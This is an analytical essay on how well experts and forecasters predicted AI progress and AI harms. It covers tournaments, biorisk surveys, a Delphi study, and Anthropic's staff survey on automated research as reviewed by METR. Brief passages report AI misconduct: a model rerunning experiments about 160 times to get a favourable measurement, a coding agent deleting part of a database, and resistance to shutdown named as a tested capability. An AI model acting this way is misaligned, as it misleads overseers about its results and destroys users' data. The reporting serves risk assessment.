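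Later forecasters expected a solution sooner, but few expected one as early as it came. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered a LEAP survey that covered the Millennium problems (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

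In 2020, the user isinlor asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* on the public forecasting site Metaculus. In November 2025, 230 people put the chance at 38%. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI system that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't qualify under that question because of Alpöge's part in it, though it clearly meets LEAP's wording.

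Mathematicians were surprised too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases at another 27%. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Knowledge of AI or mathematics did not reliably lead people to expect this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did expect it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

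### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known individual predictions erred in the other direction. The website AI Forecast Ledger grades prominent claims about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It marked four as misses, all of them too fast:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
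- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

Hinton has since admitted the mistake, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*. The one successful prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

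A list of the "loudest" predictions will include many extreme ones, so it does not show how well company leaders forecast in general. Grading predictions as right or wrong also treats a delay of six months like a delay of thirty years. Todd suggests a more forgiving rule, that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. This error is small for short forecasts. But when Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025, leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. If a four-year forecast also took three times as long, the upper end of Todd's range, 2029 would become about 2037.

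Motivated reasoning may distort leaders' forecasts, because leaders have a financial interest in making progress look fast. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the panel's industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, which suggests that working in the industry is not enough to distort a forecast. Leaders could still be biased, since they have more at stake than other industry professionals and speak to investors.

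Whether a forecast looks too fast also depends on the measure. By Todd's account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, has a fairly good record, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of the real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. By this measure, the scenario's figures were more than 110 times too high for both companies, while estimates that extrapolate METR's benchmark were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

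These findings are compatible, since models can improve quickly on tidy benchmark tasks and much more slowly on messy work. People who were asked to forecast a benchmark and guessed too low were still wrong, despite Naam's data. But performance on real tasks matters more for estimating harm, because an attacker using AI has to succeed outside a test.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Anchoring on the status quo would produce many of these misses, because forecasters who start from today's level and adjust too little will underestimate a fast-moving technology. Some forecasters also started from a level that was too low. LEAP told its panel that AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. AI Digest's figure of $4.7 billion for company revenue was several months old, and actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

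On the revenue question, the median forecaster expected growth from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall from the actual $30.4 billion. That part of the error is not anchoring bias, because forecasters applied a reasonable growth factor to an incorrect number. The rest came from expecting too little growth, which could be anchoring or just a bad guess about an industry that grew almost fivefold in a year.

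Anchoring explains other results poorly. Forecasters expected far too much change in climate technology. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from an outdated score of 55% when the best score was already about 72%, but the median forecast was still too high.

Todd blames some of his own errors on misreading a logarithmic trend. On such a trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months, and expects two more points every six months, will forecast 12% after another two years, but the score will be 64% if it keeps doubling. Doubling cannot continue up to 100%, however, and some respondents made the opposite mistake on SWE-Bench Verified. They overestimated scores because they expected them to rise sharply once they reached the steep part of the curve.

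This error does not seem to explain the METR forecasts. The panel forecast a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours over eight months, which is a doubling about every seven months. It apparently expected exponential rather than linear growth but chose too slow a rate.

Ranges that are too narrow are harder to detect with so few resolved questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasting crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

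LEAP's forecasts show an indirect sign of overconfidence. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. The full spread of opinion is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own distribution (1/√0.49). Experts who thought their colleagues equally well informed should have given wider ranges, which would have made the outcomes less surprising but would not have corrected medians that were too low. For example, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, a level that AI passed in 2026.

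Many of the misses may also have had a single cause. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the unexpected success of large language models could have produced all four. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts. In that case, the experts' record on these questions is only weak evidence that they forecast poorly.

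A surprise in 2022 cannot explain misses by people who had already seen ChatGPT, but Todd describes what may have been a second surprise. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new. This could explain the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and perhaps revenue. Two surprises in the same direction do not establish a lasting bias, since that would happen half the time by chance. The METR forecasts from spring 2026 are the best evidence here that forecasters were adjusting too slowly, because by then the faster trend had lasted for more than a year.

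### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Accuracy on the tournament's early questions has not yet shown whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, which was one hope for the tournament. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as people who expected this later.

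Part of the reason may be that only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and most participants missed in the same direction on those. The 2030 questions could better distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. But the link could also be weak because forecasting a benchmark score and judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe require different knowledge.

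The Institute examined the long-run disagreement directly in April and May 2023. It asked 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

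The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. However, the Institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the foundation that funded the project had suggested some of the concerned participants. Experts with less settled views might have changed them more.

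The participants also found few questions whose answers would soon do much to resolve their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as resisting attempts to shut them down. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about later developments, such as how often AI systems would acquire dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

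The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, had driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Either assumption could act as an anchor, and events since 2022 do not show which is the better starting point. AI abilities have changed much faster than the sceptics' assumption would suggest, but GDP and employment have so far changed about as slowly as most forecasters expected.

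## Estimates of harms that have no precedent

An expert who estimates the chance of an epidemic started with AI help has no earlier case to start from, unlike one who forecasts a benchmark score and can start from last year's. Availability bias could lower the estimate, because no example comes to mind, or raise it, because the expert thinks of a vivid case of something else, such as COVID-19.

Forecasters seem to agree more when they have some history to draw on. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risks than biorisk experts did. But Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, found the smallest gap for natural pathogens, which have caused many pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1%, and the median expert at 0.85%.

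### An epidemic caused by people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, was then the largest study of expert opinion on whether large language models could help people use biological weapons. The Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the whole group had a doctorate. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

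The Institute then described 13 results that AI might achieve in early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the initial estimate. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

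Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

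The 0.3% and 1.5% estimates are consistent only if experts thought such a result unlikely by early 2026. Let p be the chance of it and r the risk of an epidemic without it. The overall risk is then a weighted average:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r cannot be negative, p can be at most 20%. This limit holds exactly for one person's estimates and only roughly for a group's medians. Experts who expected the result after 2030 could give both figures without contradicting themselves. But once they learned that o3 had achieved it, their estimates should have risen towards 1.5%.

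A later survey gives some reason to doubt that this happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result was public. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. These were different panels, and some members may not have heard of the result or may have trusted the safeguards on the models. A new AI ability may also seem more dangerous when a survey describes it and asks what would follow than when people hear about it among other news. That would be a form of availability bias, because the question itself provides the example.

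In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The Institute also asked how two safeguards would change this estimate. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the increase. This is encouraging, but the experts had no experience of such a threat or of these safeguards working against it.

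Starting from a list of past cases can make experts depend less on whatever comes to mind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, combines historical case studies and the frequency of comparable events with expert judgement. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085).

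Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and arrived at similar medians. The estimates are also close to the Institute's, which is mildly reassuring. But both studies relied on expert judgement to estimate the effect of AI, for which there are no historical cases.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, produced much higher numbers. It was a three-round Delphi study, led from MIT, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons, but rated the severity only of those they said they knew about, so 34 people were eligible to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate lack of transparency.

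The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds. In the later rounds, the survey form was pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also gave the experts an anchor.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

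| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
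| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without further measures, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With the cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

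Surprisingly, toxic content and an AI catastrophe in the ordinary sense both exceed the same 5% mark. This is partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9% although the median is 1%. The panel did disagree most about how many points to put on catastrophe, and one expert put 40 there for governance failure.

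The five boxes probably raised the figures too. People who divide points among listed options tend to put something in each, a tendency decision researchers call partition dependence. An equal split would put 20 points on catastrophe, so an expert who believed the chance was 1% but went halfway towards that split would answer 10.5%.

The definition of catastrophe causes more trouble. Either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths qualifies, which equates one death with $100,000. American regulators typically value preventing a death at roughly a hundred times that. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with losses on this scale, but several experts added up losses from many small events. Some read the threshold as $20 billion a year for five years, and one of them wrote that AI-enabled scams had already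 passed it, which would make the right answer for fraud close to 100%.

Another expert called the question "severely flawed" because a loss can count as catastrophic even if society as a whole is flourishing. For example, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. The same expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, since the scale has no level for it. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when they raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some current losses already exceeded the lower figure. A Delphi study should clear up such misunderstandings between rounds, yet the experts wrote these comments in the second and third rounds.

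The result for AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient, is the clearest sign that the form of the question affected the ratings. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and warned against reading much into the result, but it is still one of the 24 risks with estimates above 5%.

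Even so, the form does not fully explain the answers. Splitting points equally across the five severity levels would give an average of 3, but the five highest-rated risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. The panel also gave dangerous capabilities a higher chance of catastrophe than false information (21.5% against 12.8%). The experts probably do believe that some of these risks are worse than others and that all could be serious. The percentages are much less trustworthy than the ordering, and Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

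They also say that a 10% risk of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. That comparison is valid only if the catastrophe is of the kind those frameworks cover. Dam-safety rules, for example, concern deaths from a dam failure, not the total cost of many unrelated losses.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP asked about more sharply defined events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

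Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies about a 16% chance of an event by 2031 (62% × 25%). The Delphi panel gave higher figures to at least five separate risks over almost the same period, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. If the two studies had measured the same thing, the higher threshold should have made the Delphi figures lower. The Delphi study's use of means, its long list of intangible harms and its counting of accumulated losses could all contribute to the difference, and its panel may also have been more worried.

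Accumulated losses could matter a great deal for cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cyber-enabled losses to the FBI in 2025, and at that rate the total would pass $100 billion in five years. LEAP's experts expected yearly losses to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They could base these forecasts on a published figure, but they had nothing comparable for an AI catastrophe.

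LEAP also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on AI progress up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

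The panel has underestimated AI progress in the past, which is a reason to take the rapid-progress scenario seriously. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

Members of the public gave the smaller event half the probability that superforecasters did, even though they have less specialist knowledge to set against dramatic news coverage. These results do not seem to fit the explanation that news stories frighten the public while experts know better. Availability could instead have lowered the public's estimate if people could not recall an AI accident of that size. They may also expect AI to be less capable.

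Several years of alarming AI news have not obviously raised experts' estimates. In the 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT, AI experts gave a catastrophe of this size a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 5% and 10% for the same dates, even assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members, so this comparison would not reveal a small change, but it would probably reveal a large rise.

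### Vivid cases and reasonable updating

There is very little direct evidence that availability distorts AI experts' estimates of harm. No published study appears to have measured those estimates before and after a prominent AI incident, and none of the three studies above varied which examples people saw.

The survey by Parry and colleagues, which followed a laboratory trial, comes closest to a before-and-after test. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Forecasters had expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the models gave no detectable help. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, but the panels were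 too small for firm conclusions about which group of forecasters was best.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing that the laboratory result was null. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This looks like sensible updating, a modest change in the right direction. However, the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, which may account for part of the change. People may well react differently to an attack that fills the news for weeks.

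The Delphi study contains weaker hints. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but only 20th in severity among the experts who rated it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially salient, and that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people. The second explanation seems just as likely for a risk that includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties.

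Several experts in that study supported their ratings with recent cases, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator and a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database. The published comments cannot show how common such reasoning was, because the organisers favoured comments that named something concrete when selecting them. Citing a vivid case can also be reasonable. One expert gave no points to "minor" harm, citing the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. That level excludes any deaths, so the inference is sound if AI contributed to the death. But the case is hardly any evidence about the chance of a million deaths, and an expert who raised their estimate of that chance because of it would be showing availability bias.

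In LEAP's survey, forecasters drew opposite conclusions from a prominent event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some took it as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for a major government to restrict a release soon. Others expected governments to act later, because companies' voluntary restraint could take the place of regulation. Both arguments use the decision as evidence about when governments will act, and it is plainly relevant to that question.

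Bayes' rule gives a standard way to calculate how far evidence should shift a probability. It multiplies the odds of an outcome by how many times more likely the evidence is if that outcome is coming than if it is not. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% should raise it to about 4% after an incident that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. To justify a jump to 20%, the expert would have to consider the incident about 12 times as likely. But experts can disagree in good faith about that ratio, so a large jump after an incident would not prove bias.

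A cleaner test would use an incident that every expert already knows about. Researchers would remind a random half of the panel of the incident, then ask everyone for the same estimates. The reminder would contain no new information, so if the reminded half gave higher estimates, updating on new evidence could not be the reason.

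## Anthropic's staff survey on whether a model can replace a researcher

AI companies also use expert judgement to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and the experts are often their own employees. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

### From tests to a survey

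Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for models that cross them. A model would cross the threshold for automated research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess and control the risks in time.

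Anthropic had built automated tests that any model at the threshold should pass, so failing them would show that a model had not reached it. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a task that involved speeding up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with experimental supporting software. On a set of small research projects, the model scored 0.61. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had not reached the threshold.

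Passing the tests did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, because the tests consist of well-defined tasks, while a researcher also has to manage vague projects for weeks and decide which ones matter. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on the survey and called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### What the staff answered

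Anthropic asked the participants whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher in their own area, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software and tools that help a model work through long tasks.

| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
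| Already possible | 2 |

Some of the five who thought replacement likely or already possible had given other answers inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as zero out of 16.

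Participants also estimated how much more productive the model made them, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or a doubling of output, and a few very high answers raised the mean to 152%. Several participants thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week-long task in under a day with some guidance. But it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code.

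The choice of participants probably affected these figures. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), none thought the model could fully automate the job. In February 2026 Anthropic included people who used the models less, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do.

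Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Its summary of the survey gave the final result but left out the five initial answers, which appeared only in the system card.

### METR's review

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in spring 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low, but finds the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish it.

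One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40%, and had been right, Anthropic would still have counted zero out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

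Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that even a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold should trigger the safeguards. The 10% figure is debatable, but the objection to the 50% cut-off is hard to answer. It would hold even if every participant were perfectly calibrated and had no stake in the result.

The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards answering "unlikely". Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR suggested this phrase could anchor employees on a low estimate of the model's capabilities, but rated the problem as minor. Nobody has tested how large the effect was.

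METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose two participants misread the question and wrongly answered "likely", while two others wrongly answered "unlikely". Following up only with those who answered "likely" would leave the other two mistakes uncorrected, so the number of "likely" answers could only fall. Employees may also feel more pressure in a conversation with colleagues than when filling in a form, which is one reason some elicitation methods collect estimates privately.

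Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason to expect that the conversations had put strong pressure on them, though it had seen only summaries. Asking people to explain inconsistent answers is good practice, but Anthropic could have made the follow-up fairer by also questioning some of the other 11, or by having an outsider ask the questions.

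One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. The Risk Report also left out the word "modest", which the survey used to describe the improvements in scaffolding. This omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

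METR published two versions of its review on 8 May 2026. One covered the Risk Report as Anthropic issued it, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct both points. Neither correction would affect the objections to the survey.

METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. If five of the 16 say yes, as they initially did, the share could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 59%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but it would not correct a mistaken view of the model shared by most of the staff.

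METR's last major objection was that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without completely replacing anyone. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Even then, staff could truthfully answer that the model can't replace a researcher.

METR would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 less capable than the threshold required, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence is stronger than the survey, but the evidence from public use came too late to inform the release decision.

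### Later models in 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, generally scored below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, so Anthropic did not need a new survey to conclude that Sonnet had not crossed the threshold either. As a precaution, the company still applied the safeguards that crossing it would have required.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up this time, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

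At most five of 18 participants (28%) placed Mythos Preview at or near the level of a junior researcher, compared with five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 in the first round. Yet Anthropic's own measurements showed that the new model's capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend. Samples this small could easily miss a real change in opinion, but a survey that gives nearly the same result for such different models is of little use for deciding when a model has reached a capability threshold.

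Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Replacing every researcher is much harder than replacing a junior one. The second criterion partly addresses METR's objection about acceleration without full automation.

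The survey now had a smaller role. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders, and instead published examples of the model's failures. In one, the user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance.

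Outsiders can examine such examples of failure more easily than a count of votes. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and they cannot show how often the model succeeds. One person's overall impression, however well informed, is also harder to check than 18 separate answers.

Anthropic wrote that its later model Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this. By August, according to a news article carried by Webull, the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because even its most concrete tests no longer showed further improvement. In a post on the August *Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external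 review of the report but had not done so.

### How well developers judge their own speed

METR's own earlier experiment had made it doubt that employees could judge how AI affected their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

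The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Outside economists predicted 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. After finishing the work, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
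|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The slowdown finding, which applied to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their own code extremely well, is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first experiment were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

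METR considered even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, and METR thought it likely that the tools now sped up work more than in early 2025.

The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant. The programmers could not tell whether AI had helped or hindered them, even though they had just done the work themselves. They may have noticed how quickly AI wrote code and paid less attention to the time they spent waiting for, checking and correcting its output. Better tools would make "AI helps me" true more often, but would not necessarily make anyone better at judging how much it helps.

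For the question about replacing a researcher, however, the direction of this error is reassuring. People who overestimate how much AI helps them should also be too quick to say that it can do a colleague's job, yet most of Anthropic's participants said it could not. Participants may also have erred in the other direction, because they had to forecast three months of scaffolding improvements, and forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. METR was particularly sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of what better scaffolding would achieve with a model they had barely used.

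### From productivity to the pace of research

Self-reports became more important once Anthropic's threshold depended on the speed of AI progress. The Decoder describes an internal survey of 130 employees in March 2026, in which the median participant estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's research on how developers overestimate such gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

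*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes several things the fourfold figure could mean. One is that employees would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, but some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be as productive as it is with AI. It guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

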